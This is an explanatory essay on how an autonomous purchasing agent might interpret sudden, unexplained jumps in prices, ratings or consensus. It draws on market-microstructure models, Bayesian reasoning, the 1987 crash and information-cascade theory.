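# How an AI Agent Should Interpret Sudden Unexplained Shifts in Signals from Other Agents

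## What can a sudden change in a shared signal mean?

An autonomous agent, a program that pursues a goal without a person approving each step, seldom observes the world directly. It relies on what other agents, human or artificial, have done or reported. Shared signals are public quantities that many agents produce together, such as a market price, a product's average rating or a group's majority answer. No single participant sets such a signal, so it can jump without anyone giving a reason. An agent that depends on the signal then has to infer the cause from the jump and whatever else it can look up.

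In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer's purchasing agent buys electronic components on an online exchange and needs 1,000 units of one component within the month. At 10:14 the component trades at $10.00. A minute later it trades at $8.80, a fall of 12%. The agent searches the news and the suppliers' announcements and finds no explanation. Somebody may know that a cheaper substitute is about to reach the market. A distributor may have sold stock quickly to make payroll, or there may be an error in the data feed.

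### Prices, ratings and consensus

A price aggregates what buyers and sellers know and want, weighted by how much money they put behind it. In his classic account, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces held by separate people. If a new use for tin appears or a source of tin disappears, the price rises and tin users everywhere economise. Hardly any of them know which happened, and Hayek thought it very significant that they do not need to. Both of those causes make tin scarcer. But a misplaced decimal point also changes the quoted price, so a buyer who ignores causes will sometimes adjust to a change in scarcity that never happened.

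A price is a weaker signal in a market with few buyers than in a busy one, because it takes less money to push down. Sellers who push a price below what the asset is worth lose money to whoever buys, and they have to sell more when there are more standing offers to buy. *Bitcoin Crashes to $17K on Kraken as Exchange Refuses to Reverse Trades* (Cole, 2026) reports that on November 21, 2026, bitcoin fell to about US$16,900 on the Canadian-dollar market of the exchange Kraken, some 71% below its price elsewhere. In the fifteen minutes around the low, 10.69 bitcoin were sold in 122 trades below the equivalent of $20,000, for a total of less than $214,000. Driving the price that low surely cost more, since heavy selling had begun twelve hours earlier.

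An average rating combines reported experiences, usually counting each report equally regardless of what the reporter had at stake. The more reports it already includes, the less each new one changes it. If 400 buyers have given a component supplier an average of 4.5 stars, it takes 67 new one-star ratings to bring the average down to 4.0. If only 10 buyers had produced the same average, it would take two. Posting a fake rating requires an account and perhaps a purchase, and carries the risk that the platform notices.

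A consensus, such as the majority answer of several AI agents to the same question, combines many judgments, but it can shift when only a few of them change. If nine agents split five to four, one agent changing its answer reverses the result. A larger shift can also have a single cause if the agents did not reach their views separately. If all nine read the same document before answering, anyone who edits that document can change all nine answers at once. Agents with common data or models are also prone to correlated error, the tendency to be wrong together, so a unanimous switch among them may rest on a single mistake.

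### Five explanations for a jump

The vocabulary for the purchasing agent's problem comes mostly from the study of financial markets. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, modelled a market with three kinds of participant. An informed trader acts on private information about what the asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons that have nothing to do with its worth. Market makers stand ready to trade with everybody and set the quoted price. What the market makers see is the order flow, purchases minus sales over some period, and they cannot tell the informed part of it from the rest. In Kyle's model every price change therefore comes from a surprise in the order flow, and a large sale lowers the price whether the seller knows something or merely needs cash. (Formal models of learning from prices work out how far the price should move.)

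**Private information** is the explanation that most deserves attention, because the change in the signal then carries real news. Several suspected cases come from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (ABC 10 News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Kalshi was examining a handful of small long-shot bets that had correctly picked the next White House press secretary. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) found that bets predicting war with Iran spiked on Polymarket, a rival, an hour before the American strikes began. Such timing is suggestive but not conclusive, because people tend to look for suspicious bets among the winners, and when thousands of people bet, some long shots win by luck.

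A third case shows how learning more about a trader can change the interpretation of the same bets. The New York Times reported in November 2026 that researchers at Vanderbilt University had flagged large winning bets that a trader had placed on two Senate races before favourable polls came out. Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory*, examined the trader's public blockchain records and found a long history of large, risky trades. The trader had also held the bets until Election Day instead of selling when the polls moved the market, and seems to have placed two of them ten minutes after one of the polls came out. Two experts who reviewed this evidence saw no strong sign of foul play.

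**Noise** is movement that comes from actions unrelated to the underlying value, such as the distributor's payroll sale. The economist Fischer Black argued in *Noise* (1986) that there would be very little trading in individual shares without people who trade on worthless information, believing it is good, and that these same people put errors into prices. In one of his examples, a company joins the Standard & Poor's 500 index, so some investors have to buy its shares, and the price rises for a time though nobody has learned anything about the company. Black added that informed traders can never be sure they are not trading on noise, since the market price may already reflect their information.

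Prices often jump without any apparent news. *Stock price jumps* (2008) matched minute-by-minute stock returns against several news feeds and found that neither company news nor market-wide news could explain how often prices jumped or how far. Large trades did not explain the jumps either. The paper conjectured that most jumps happen when ordinary fluctuations in order flow occur while almost no standing offers are left. A later study, *Riding Wavelets* (2024), found that only about 4.3% of jumps came within three minutes of a news item. That figure probably understates the share related to news, because it misses news that affects a company indirectly, such as an oil announcement that moves a whole sector. Still, most jumps have no matching news, so the purchasing agent learns little from finding none.

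**Copying** means that agents act because others have acted. Economists call it herding when an agent goes against its own private information to follow what the majority did earlier. From outside, copying is hard to distinguish from agents responding separately to the same thing. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that in the classical models of herding, agents move together because of a signal or an incentive they share. If ten sellers each heard about the cheaper substitute, they count as ten or nearly ten pieces of evidence, but if nine of them were only following the first, they count as closer to one.

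**Manipulation** is moving a signal so that others form a false belief or react in a way that benefits the manipulator. For example, somebody might sell a few hundred components at falling prices, wait for automated sellers to follow, and buy back a larger quantity at the lowest price. Unlike an informed seller, who makes money when the truth comes out, a manipulator makes money from how others react before then.

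**Malfunction** covers faults in either the feed or a participant's trading program. A faulty feed may report a trade at $8.80 that never took place, while a faulty program may actually sell at that price, at which anyone could have bought. The low-priced trades on Kraken were real. The exchange said that its platform had processed orders correctly and that its security teams had found no evidence of a breach. Market participants suggested trouble with Canadian-dollar liquidity or automated trading, but Cole notes that Kraken had not confirmed any particular trader, algorithm or market-making failure as the cause.

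These causes often occur together. Bitcoin dropped below $56,000 in the same month, and Duprey (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes Below $56,000 as $2.7 Billion Crypto Liquidation Wipes Out Traders*, describes how forced selling turned a slow two-week slide into an overnight plunge. The forced selling then stopped as abruptly as it had started, and the price bounced. The sellers at the end of the slide were not expressing a view about bitcoin, whatever began it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) sketches a similar chain in an imagined electricity market where AI agents trade for households. The agents take a first signal as advice to buy, their automatic purchases nudge the price up, other agents copy the momentum, and media coverage adds to it. The later steps would look much the same whether the first signal was true or planted.

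An agent that asks only whether a shift is information or manipulation overlooks most of the possible explanations. Specialists' lists also vary. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites Ng's classification of AI-driven flash crashes into herding, cascades of errors, and disinformation, which correspond roughly to copying, malfunction, and manipulation. A purchasing agent also needs the other two explanations because it has to make decisions about ordinary jumps as well as crashes.

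### Weighing explanations with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way of revising a belief in the light of evidence, and for comparing two explanations its odds form is the most convenient:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose the purchasing agent has seen only the fall and considers private information four times as likely as manipulation. The odds are then 4 to 1, or 80% to 20% if there are no other possibilities. The agent now checks three other exchanges that sell the same component and finds that their prices have not moved.

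If somebody really knew of a cheaper substitute, it would be odd for prices on other exchanges not to move. The component would be worth less everywhere, and an informed seller would have reason to sell wherever there were buyers. The probability of unmoved prices might then be 0.1, which allows for a seller with access to only one exchange. A manipulator may well have picked one thin market and left the rest alone, so the probability under manipulation might be 0.6. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.6, or one sixth. Multiplying the earlier odds of 4 to 1 by this ratio gives 4 to 6, so the probability of private information falls from 80% to 40%. All of these numbers are invented, and an agent would need records of past jumps to improve them.

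The 40% is a share of only the probability assigned to these two explanations. *Bayes' rule, odds form*, an online tutorial, illustrates this with a murder mystery. The odds among three suspects are correct however much probability the detective reserves for everyone else, but the probability that any one of them did it depends heavily on that reserve. Suppose the purchasing agent adds noise to its list of explanations, with the same starting weight as private information. It sets the probability of unmoved prices under noise at 0.5, because a payroll sale may also hit only one exchange.

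| Explanation | Starting weight | Probability that other exchanges have not moved | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private information | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 13% |
| Manipulation | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% |
| Noise | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 67% |

The odds of information to manipulation are still 2 to 3, but the probability of information has dropped from 40% to 13%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* states that, in general, a probability calculated over a list of explanations is an upper bound, because adding a missing explanation can only lower it. A doctor who has not thought of the right disease has the same problem.

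The rule also requires that no two explanations on the list can both be true, and the chains described above break that condition. A fall that begins with an informed sale and grows by copying would count under two headings. One remedy is to let each heading refer only to what started the movement. Another is to list the mixtures separately, so that "information, then copying" and "manipulation, then copying" compete as explanations in their own right. That makes for a longer list, but it suits an agent that cares how much of the 12% will last. (Which tests best separate the explanations is a subject of its own.)

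### Value, other agents and action

Even if the purchasing agent knew exactly what caused the change, it would still have to work out what the component is worth, what other agents will do next, and what to do itself.

The agent should not expect a price to be a precise measure of worth. Black proposed calling a market efficient if its price is between half and twice its value, and guessed that almost all markets meet this standard at least 90% of the time. If he is roughly right, $10.00 and $8.80 could both reflect the same underlying value, and the jump may have moved the price closer to that value or further from it.

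An agent's forecast of what other agents will do can favor the opposite action from its estimate of value. Suppose the purchasing agent is sure that the component is worth $10 and that somebody is manipulating the price. It may also expect other companies' software to sell automatically as the price drops, much as forced sellers did in the bitcoin plunge, and to push the price to $7 before it recovers. The agent would then be right to wait ten minutes before buying, even though it already considers $8.80 a bargain.

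What to do now depends on both of these and on the agent's own circumstances. If we set aside the possible dip to $7 and return to the two-way comparison, we can assume that the price settles at $8 if the fall reflects private information and returns to $10 if it reflects manipulation. Before checking the other exchanges, the agent gave private information a probability of 80%, so it expected a later price of 0.8 × $8 + 0.2 × $10 = $8.40, and waiting looked better than paying $8.80. The check lowered that probability to 40%, which raises the expected later price to $9.20, so buying now saves an expected 40 cents a part. The check has reversed the decision, although the agent still doesn't know the cause. If the factory would stand idle tomorrow without the parts, the agent should buy at either probability. If the exchange might cancel trades made at abnormal prices, the low price is worth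 less than it seems. Kraken let its trades stand, but a buyer could not have counted on that beforehand.

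## How much should an agent learn from a price that moves without news?

The $8 and $10 at which the purchasing agent expected the price to settle were guesses. Economists have models for calculating the right revision from quantities an agent could in principle estimate, chiefly how many traders are informed and how much of the trading is noise. The standard one is the noisy rational expectations model, in which traders learn from the price, knowing that it mixes private information with noise. "Rational expectations" means that the traders have correctly learned from long experience how prices relate to values.

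### Why noise hides what informed traders know

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes a market for one risky asset. Anyone can pay to learn θ, one part of the asset's future value. Nobody can predict the rest, which has variance σ². A fraction f of traders have paid, and the others see only the price P. The asset's supply, x, also varies, and the uninformed traders cannot observe it. On the component exchange, the distributor's payroll sale would count as an increase in x.

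An informed trader buys more the further θ lies above the price, and buys less the more he dislikes risk. If we leave out interest, his demand is (θ − P) / (aσ²), where a measures his aversion to risk. The price settles where total demand equals supply:

f × (θ − P) / (aσ²) + (1 − f) × (uninformed demand at P) = x

An uninformed trader knows the price, and knows how much traders like himself want to buy at that price. Pálvölgyi and Venter (2015), in *Multiple Equilibria in Noisy Rational Expectations Economies*, point out that he can therefore rearrange the equation and compute one number:

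θ − Cx, where C = aσ² / f

But he cannot split this number into its two parts. A low value could mean that the informed traders have bad news or that somebody has dumped stock to raise cash.

The trader can still make a sensible guess about θ. Suppose θ has a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of $1, the supply term Cx has a standard deviation of $2, and today the number is $1.20 lower than usual. The variances are 1 and 4, so θ accounts for a fifth of the variation, and the trader should lower his estimate of θ by a fifth of $1.20, or 24 cents. If twice as many traders were informed, C would be half as large, the supply term's standard deviation would fall to $1, and the same reading would justify lowering the estimate by 60 cents.

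If supply did not vary at all, the price would reveal θ exactly, and everyone would know what the informed traders know. Grossman and Stiglitz showed that this cannot last when information costs money. Each informed trader could stop paying the fee, read the price, and do just as well, so nobody would pay. But if nobody pays, the price contains no information, and paying becomes worthwhile again as long as the fee is not too high. No number of informed traders is therefore stable. A market needs some noise so that informed traders can earn back what they paid.

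How informative the price ends up being depends on that cost. In the model's equilibrium, the share of the price's variance that comes from noise is

(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where c is the fee and n is the variance of θ divided by σ², a measure of how much the fee buys. With n = 1 and ac = 0.05, noise makes up about 11% of the price's variance. Doubling the fee raises this to 22%. The variability of supply does not appear in the formula, which Grossman and Stiglitz themselves found remarkable. When supply becomes more erratic, information becomes more profitable, more traders buy it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

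An agent should be careful about relying on this result during a jump. The cancelling takes time because it depends on people deciding to become informed. If a burst of forced selling arrives within a minute, f stays the same while the noise grows, so for that minute the price deserves less weight than its long-run record would suggest.

Noise also explains why people trade with each other at all. In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved the no-trade theorem. It concerns traders who dislike risk, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have already made every exchange that benefits them all. If some of them then receive private information, they still will not trade, because anyone's willingness to take the other side is bad news. In one of the paper's examples, two people each have private evidence that their own side of an even-money bet is two-thirds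 likely to win. Both would accept if they considered only their own evidence. But once each works out when the other would accept, they realise that the bet can go through only in the one case where their combined evidence leaves the chances even. With the slightest dislike of risk, both decline. The theorem does not apply to the purchasing agent, because its factory needs parts, but the agent should still ask why somebody is willing to sell at $8.80.

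In Milgrom and Stokey's market, the price can change even though nobody trades, and the change is so informative that it "swamps" each trader's private knowledge. An agent in such a market should rely on the price and ignore its own research. Martin Hellwig's 1980 model supports a more moderate approach. In it, many traders each have a separate piece of evidence. Their individual errors cancel out in a large market, but the price still doesn't fully reflect their pooled knowledge because of what *Noise and aggregation of information in large markets* describes as shocks to the number of tradable shares. In a closely related model, *Information Aggregation in a Noisy Rational Expectations Economy* (1981), each trader bases his estimate on both his own evidence and the price. A purchasing agent with a good contact at a supplier should likewise combine the contact's information with what it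 infers from the price.

### How far an order should move the price

In Kyle's one-period model, which can be solved by hand, market makers set a price from the order flow. The asset's value v has a standard deviation of σv around the current price p₀, and noise traders' net purchases have a standard deviation of σu around zero. One informed trader knows v and buys x shares (or sells, if x is negative), expecting the price to rise by λ for every share of net buying.

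Since the noise traders' purchases average zero, the informed trader expects to pay p₀ + λx per share. His expected profit is

(v − p₀ − λx) × x

which is largest at x = (v − p₀) / (2λ). He buys less than he would at a fixed price, because each additional share makes all the others dearer.

The market makers compete until they only break even on average, so they set the price equal to the expected value of the asset given the order flow. If we write β for 1 / (2λ), the order flow is β(v − p₀) plus noise. The best estimate of how much value changes per share of order flow is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the order flow:

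λ = βσv² / (β²σv² + σu²)

Substituting β = 1 / (2λ) and solving gives

λ = σv / (2σu)

Each share traded moves the price by half the standard deviation of value divided by the standard deviation of noise trading. Bulatov, Kyle and Livdan later proved that the model has no other equilibrium, even if the trader and the market makers can use much more complicated strategies.

If the asset's value has a standard deviation of $10 and noise trading has a standard deviation of 1,000 shares, each share of net buying raises the price by half a cent, so net buying of 2,000 shares raises it by $10. If the standard deviation of noise trading is 2,000 shares instead, the same net buying raises the price by only $5, because noise trading alone often produces an imbalance that large.

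In Kyle's model, an outsider should trust price movements as much in the noisier market as in the quieter one. The informed trader responds to the extra noise by doubling his own trades, which he can now hide more easily, and his expected profit doubles from $5,000 to $10,000. The price varies as much as before and still contains half of the informed trader's information, measured by variance. The market makers have already discounted the order flow for noise, so an agent that sees only the price should respond to a $10 rise by raising its estimate of the value by the full $10. The value still has a standard deviation of about $7 around that estimate.

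This advice depends on how well the market makers estimate the noise. Suppose that noise trading has doubled to 2,000 shares and neither they nor the informed trader have noticed. Net buying of 2,000 shares still raises the price by $10. But the informed trader still trades only 100 shares for every dollar of mispricing, so noise now contributes four times as much variance to the order flow as informed trading does, and the price should rise by only $4.

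### When the agent does not know who is trading

Traders in all of these models know how many of the others are informed. Banerjee and Green (2015), in *Signal or noise?*, considered this unrealistic because investors who are unsure about an asset's value are unlikely to be certain whether other people have private information about it. In their basic model, the other traders are either all informed or all noise traders of the kind Black described, who trust a worthless signal. The uninformed traders can work out the signal S from prices and quantities, but they cannot tell which kind of trader it came from.

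Let q be the probability that the others are informed. We measure S as a surprise, so that zero means nothing out of the ordinary, and we let k be the weight that an informed signal deserves. If the others are informed, the value should shift by kS, and if not, it should not shift at all. The expected shift is therefore

q × kS + (1 − q) × 0 = qkS

The uncertainty has two sources. One is that even an informed signal is imperfect. If σ² is the variance of the value beforehand, it drops to σ²(1 − k) after an informed signal and stays at σ² after a worthless one, which averages to σ²(1 − qk). The other source is that the agent does not know whether the right shift is kS or zero. A quantity that equals kS with probability q and zero otherwise has a variance of q(kS)² − (qkS)², which simplifies. The total is

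σ²(1 − qk) + q(1 − q)(kS)²

The last term is zero if q is 0 or 1. For a given signal, it is largest when the agent has no idea who is trading, and it grows with the square of the surprise. If σ² = 1, k = 0.8 and q = 0.5, a signal of zero reduces the variance from 1 to 0.6. A signal of 2 shifts the agent's estimate by 0.8 but raises the variance to 1.24, leaving the agent less certain of the value than before it saw the signal.

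This affects prices because whoever holds the asset wants a discount for its uncertainty. A bad surprise lowers the expected value and increases the discount, and both push the price down. A good surprise raises the expected value, but the larger discount offsets part of the gain. For example, if the discount is a quarter of the variance and we ignore the other traders' own influence on the price, a signal of 2 raises the price by 0.64 relative to a signal of zero, while a signal of −2 lowers it by 0.96. Banerjee and Green showed that if investors are averse enough to risk, the price can fall when good news gets better.

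In both of these cases the expected value shifts by the same 0.80. An agent that takes the fall of 0.96 at face value will think the news is worse than it is, and one that does the same with the rise of 0.64 will think the news is less good than it is. (This applies to prices only. Nobody demands a discount for holding an average rating.)

Banerjee and Green cite evidence of the asymmetry in real prices. In a study of voluntary company disclosures, share prices reacted on average twice as strongly to bad news as to good. The finding is consistent with their explanation but does not establish it, since investors might react this way for other reasons, and the bad news companies disclose may differ in size from the good.

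In the longer version of the model, traders learn q by comparing signals with the dividends that follow. If a dividend is far from what the signal implied, they conclude that the people who traded on the signal probably knew nothing. In one calculation, traders are initially 95% sure that the others are informed. A dividend two standard deviations from their forecast then raises the volatility of the next period's returns by about seven percentage points, because they no longer know how to interpret prices. The purchasing agent could estimate q in a similar way by recording whether later news confirmed each unexplained move on the exchange.

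### Surprises too large to believe

Banerjee and Green designed their model so that the size of a signal doesn't reveal who sent it. They note that if informed and worthless signals had different distributions, traders would also learn about each other from the signal itself. The following calculation extends their model in this way and is not one of their results.

Suppose informed signals have a standard deviation of 1 and uninformative ones a standard deviation of 3, both with bell-shaped (normal) distributions. This would suit a market where real news moves values modestly, while errors and forced sales can move the price by almost anything. The agent starts out 90% sure that the others are informed, so q = 0.9 and the odds are 9 to 1. As before, k = 0.8. The likelihood ratio of a signal S is the height of the narrow bell curve at S divided by the height of the wide one:

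likelihood ratio = 3 × e^(−4S²/9)

A signal smaller than about 1.6 is more typical of informed traders, so it raises q, while a larger one lowers it. At S = 3 the likelihood ratio is about 1/18, which turns odds of 9 to 1 in favor of information into roughly 2 to 1 against. The justified shift is kS times the revised q.

| Signal S | Revised q | Justified shift | Added variance, q(1 − q)(kS)² | Justified shift if informed signals are the wider ones |
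|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.31 | 0.38 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.28 | 2.39 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 4.00 |

As the signal gets larger, the justified shift grows, peaks at about 1.3 for a signal slightly above 2, and then falls to zero. An agent that kept q at 0.9 throughout would shift its estimate by 3.6 after a signal of 5, when the justified shift is zero.

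We can apply this to the component by treating the fall in price as the signal and assuming that one unit is 4%. The fall from $10.00 to $8.80 is then a signal of −3, which justifies cutting the estimated value by about 3.2%, or 32 cents. A smaller fall, to $9.20, would be a signal of −2 but would justify a larger cut of about 52 cents.

The last column swaps the two distributions, so that informed signals have a standard deviation of 3 and uninformative ones 1, with k unchanged. A large surprise is then more convincing than a small one, and after a signal of 5 the agent should be practically certain that the signal is informed. Shares in a small drug company just before the results of a clinical trial might behave like this. Day-to-day trading moves them a little, but the results could double the price or send it close to zero. Whether an agent should discount extreme moves or take them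 especially seriously therefore depends on whether information or noise has produced the larger moves in that market before.

This is hardest to know for the most extreme moves, because there have been few of them. The zero in the table depends heavily on the assumption that informed signals almost never reach 5. If just 1% of informed signals came from the wide distribution, a signal of 5 would justify a shift of about 0.33, and the shift would grow with the signal. An agent would be wise not to let its belief in an informed explanation drop to four in ten thousand only because it assumed a bell curve.

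### October 1987

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6% without any news that seemed to warrant it. Many people blamed portfolio insurance, a hedging strategy in which a fund sells shares or stock-index futures as the market falls to limit its losses. Such a fund sells because the price has dropped, whatever it believes about the companies, so its sales contain no private information.

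The hedgers seemed too small to blame. In traditional models, a price that falls for no good reason attracts buyers, who stop the fall. Gennotte and Leland (1990), in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*, found that this changes when buyers also learn from the price. If they don't know how much of the selling is hedging, they will mistake some of it for selling by informed traders with bad news. The lower price then makes the shares look less valuable as well as cheaper, so buyers hold back. The price falls further, which triggers more hedging sales, which look like more bad news.

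A simple calculation, much cruder than their model, shows how quickly this can get out of hand. Suppose that a sale would lower the price by 2% if nobody changed their beliefs. For each 1% that the price falls, worried buyers withdraw enough demand to lower it by a further m%, and hedgers sell enough to lower it by a further h%. The total fall then satisfies

total fall = 2% + m × total fall + h × total fall = 2% / (1 − m − h)

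With m = 0.6 and no hedgers, the 2% becomes 5%. Adding a few hedgers (h = 0.1) makes it 6.7%, and h = 0.3 makes it 20%. As m + h approaches 1, the formula stops giving a sensible answer, which means that no nearby price will balance supply and demand. The price has to jump to a much lower level, where something else brings in buyers. Gennotte and Leland found that such jumps can occur even with relatively little hedging. *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* reports figures from their paper showing that portfolio insurance covering 5% of the market can set off a 30% decline if other traders are completely unaware of the insurers' intentions.

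If the hedgers announce their sales in advance, buyers know that this part of the selling carries no news and can subtract it. In Grossman and Stiglitz's terms, the announcement turns an unknown change in x into a known one, and the price can then reveal θ about as well as it did before. The price still has to fall somewhat, because buyers want compensation for holding more shares than they planned. In the calculation above, an announcement might reduce m from 0.6 to 0.1. With h still at 0.3, the total fall drops from 20% to 3.3%, although the hedgers follow the same rule. The economist Merton Miller, whom *Crash Showed Danger of Insured Assets* also cites, thought that announcements during the crash might have brought buyers in sooner. Buyers would have had to believe the announcements, though, and a seller with bad news has a strong incentive to claim that he is only hedging.

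Economists still disagree about how much of the 1987 crash this explains. Brunnermeier and Pedersen list uncertainty about the amount of portfolio insurance as one of several sources of fragility. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* disputes the premise that the selling was small. It measures trading in "business time", which runs at each market's own pace rather than the clock's, and concludes that the imbalances behind five crash events, including those of 1929, 1987 and 2010, were outliers large enough to have caused such falls. If that is right, the 1987 crash could have happened without buyers misreading anything, because there was more stock for sale than the market could absorb. Both accounts may be partly true, since buyers can also misunderstand a large sale. But the more of the fall that was due to the size of the sales, the less of it an announcement could have prevented.

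In a more recent model by Cespa and Vives (2023), crashes are also connected with what traders cannot see. A lack of transparency can lead traders to demand more immediate trading as it becomes more expensive, when normally they would demand less. An initial shortage of willing buyers may then turn into something like a flash crash, in which prices fall far and very fast, then mostly recover soon afterwards. Making the order flow more visible improves overall welfare in this model.

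For the purchasing agent, the practical lesson is to find out who might be forced to sell before it draws conclusions from a fall. Some mechanical selling is predictable from public rules, as when an exchange liquidates loans at known prices or an index fund has to drop a company. The agent can estimate how much the price should fall from such sales and apply the reasoning about informed traders only to the remainder. (Traders who copy one another can also deepen a fall, and a manipulator can exploit buyers' readiness to infer bad news, but neither needs to happen for a crash of the kind that Gennotte and Leland describe.)

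### A liquidity crisis or a fundamental one

Buyers in 1987 needed to know whether the shares were worth less or whether there were just too many for sale. Pálvölgyi and Venter call the first a fundamental crisis and the second a liquidity crisis, and they show that the price itself could in principle reveal which it was.

Uninformed traders can compute θ − Cx, where θ is the informed traders' news and x is the supply, both measured from their averages. With C = 1, good news (θ = 1) combined with forced selling that raises supply by 2 gives −1. Bad news (θ = −2) combined with supply 1 below average also gives −1. In the standard solution of the model, the price is the same in both cases, so uninformed traders buy the same amount. That is too little in the first case, a liquidity crisis, and too much in the second, a fundamental one.

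Pálvölgyi and Venter proved that this standard solution is the only one in which the price changes smoothly with θ and x, but they also constructed infinitely many others in which it does not. In their main example, traders can infer from a price above a certain threshold that θ and x are both relatively high, and from a price below it that both are relatively low. Traders who recognise a liquidity crisis buy more, which keeps the price above the threshold. In a fundamental crisis they buy less, and the price stays below it. Their beliefs about what the price means are correct because they all act on them.

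Near the boundary between the two cases, a tiny change in information or supply can make the price jump across the threshold. Traders' estimates of the asset's value jump too, and they may want to buy more at the higher price. The jump looks like the crash in Gennotte and Leland's model, but here it happens because the uninformed traders understand the situation better than in the standard solution, not because they have misread it. A price jump is therefore poor evidence that the market has made a mistake.

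An agent could use such a threshold only if it knew where the threshold was. The theory does not determine this, because any price can serve as long as everybody treats it as the dividing line. An agent that has watched a market for years might learn its conventions. The purchasing agent, which sees $8.80 on a thin exchange for the first time, cannot know whether other traders regard that price as a sign of forced selling or of a worthless component, so it has to look for evidence outside the price.

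## When do other agents' moves stop adding information?

Other agents' decisions can provide such evidence, though agents who merely follow others add less than agents who decide independently. In the extreme case, called an information cascade, agents act the same way whatever their private information, so their actions reveal nothing new.

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) imagined 100 people arriving one after another at two neighbouring restaurants. Restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person with the only tip for A arrives first and chooses A. The second person's tip cancels out the first, so she goes by the 51% and also chooses A. She would have chosen A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did, as does everyone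 after. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

Nobody in this story reasons badly, but if the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have known about it and chosen B, and so would everyone after. Banerjee called the loss she causes the others by ignoring her tip a "herd externality". In his model, people who don't yet know their place in the queue may all agree to keep the first few from seeing each other's choices.

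### A cascade with 70% signals

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) developed the same idea in a model that is easy to calculate with. Suppose purchasing agents at many factories decide in turn whether to approve a new supplier, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent runs its own test, which is right 70% of the time, and can see earlier agents' decisions but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the agent follows its own test.

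The first agent follows its test. So does the second, because a result that contradicts the first agent's decision only balances the evidence. Both decisions therefore reveal test results. If both agents approve, the third knows of two favourable tests. Each multiplies the odds that the supplier is good by 7/3, which gives 49 to 9, or 84%. An unfavourable test of its own would lower this only to 70%, so the third agent approves whatever its test shows. The fourth agent can work this out, so it learns nothing from the third approval and approves too.

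| Approvals minus rejections so far | Probability of a good supplier before own test | After a favourable test | After an unfavourable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 1 | 70% | 84% | 50% |
| 2 | 84% | 93% | 70% |
| 102 | 84% | 93% | 70% |

If the first two agents disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third starts afresh. Two agents in a row agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so a cascade almost always starts within the first ten agents. The cascade is wrong if the two tests that started it were both wrong, which happens with probability 0.09 / 0.58, or about 16%. The probability that it is right stays at 84% even after a hundred more agents follow. If those hundred had published their test results instead, the majority result would have been right more than 99.99% of the time.

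The rule for breaking ties affects how often cascades are wrong. In the original model, an agent with balanced evidence tosses a coin. The second agent therefore sometimes approves against its own test, and cascades are wrong about 25% of the time, only slightly better than the 30% error rate of a single test. An agent loses no accuracy by following its own test in a tie, and doing so helps every later agent. In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that, for the same reason, an agent that slightly overrates its own information can improve others' decisions.

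A slightly better-informed first agent can make the whole group less accurate. If its test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second agent defers to it even when its own test gives the opposite result, and so do all the others. They end up right 71% of the time instead of 84%. An agent that sees many others follow a respected firm should therefore treat the whole group as little more than one opinion. The survey mentions that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from most junior to most senior, which avoids this kind of deference.

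Cascades also break easily. If somebody publishes one unfavourable test after a hundred approvals, the lead in evidence drops from two to one, and the next agent goes back to following its own test. Even a suspicion that circumstances have changed can be enough. In the survey's example, the right answer has a 10% chance of being redrawn just before the 101st agent decides. That agent returns to its own evidence, and the crowd eventually switches with a probability of a little over 9%, although the right answer changes only 5% of the time. The example requires private signals that are right about 90% of the time. With 70% signals and the tie rule above, the chance of a redraw would have to be at least 42%. Still, a long-standing consensus can reverse without major news, because there was never much evidence behind it.

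### Why a price can remove the reason to herd

Approving the supplier costs the same however many others have approved it, whereas an asset's market price rises as traders buy it. Suppose an asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth $100 or nothing, and market makers always set the price at its expected value given the trades so far. Each trader has a signal that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at $50, then rises to $70 after one purchase and $84 after a second.

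A third trader with an unfavourable signal values the asset at $70, just as the third purchasing agent gave the supplier a 70% chance of being good. The price is $84, so he sells. With a favourable signal he would value the asset at $93 and buy. The price already reflects everything the earlier trades revealed, so he can profit only from his own signal. Each new trade therefore reveals another signal, and the price gradually approaches the true value.

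Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, showed that price adjustments prevent herding in this way if traders have private information only about how a shock affects the asset's value. When they added uncertainty about whether a shock had occurred, herding became possible again. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, present a version of the model with numbers that experimenters have used.

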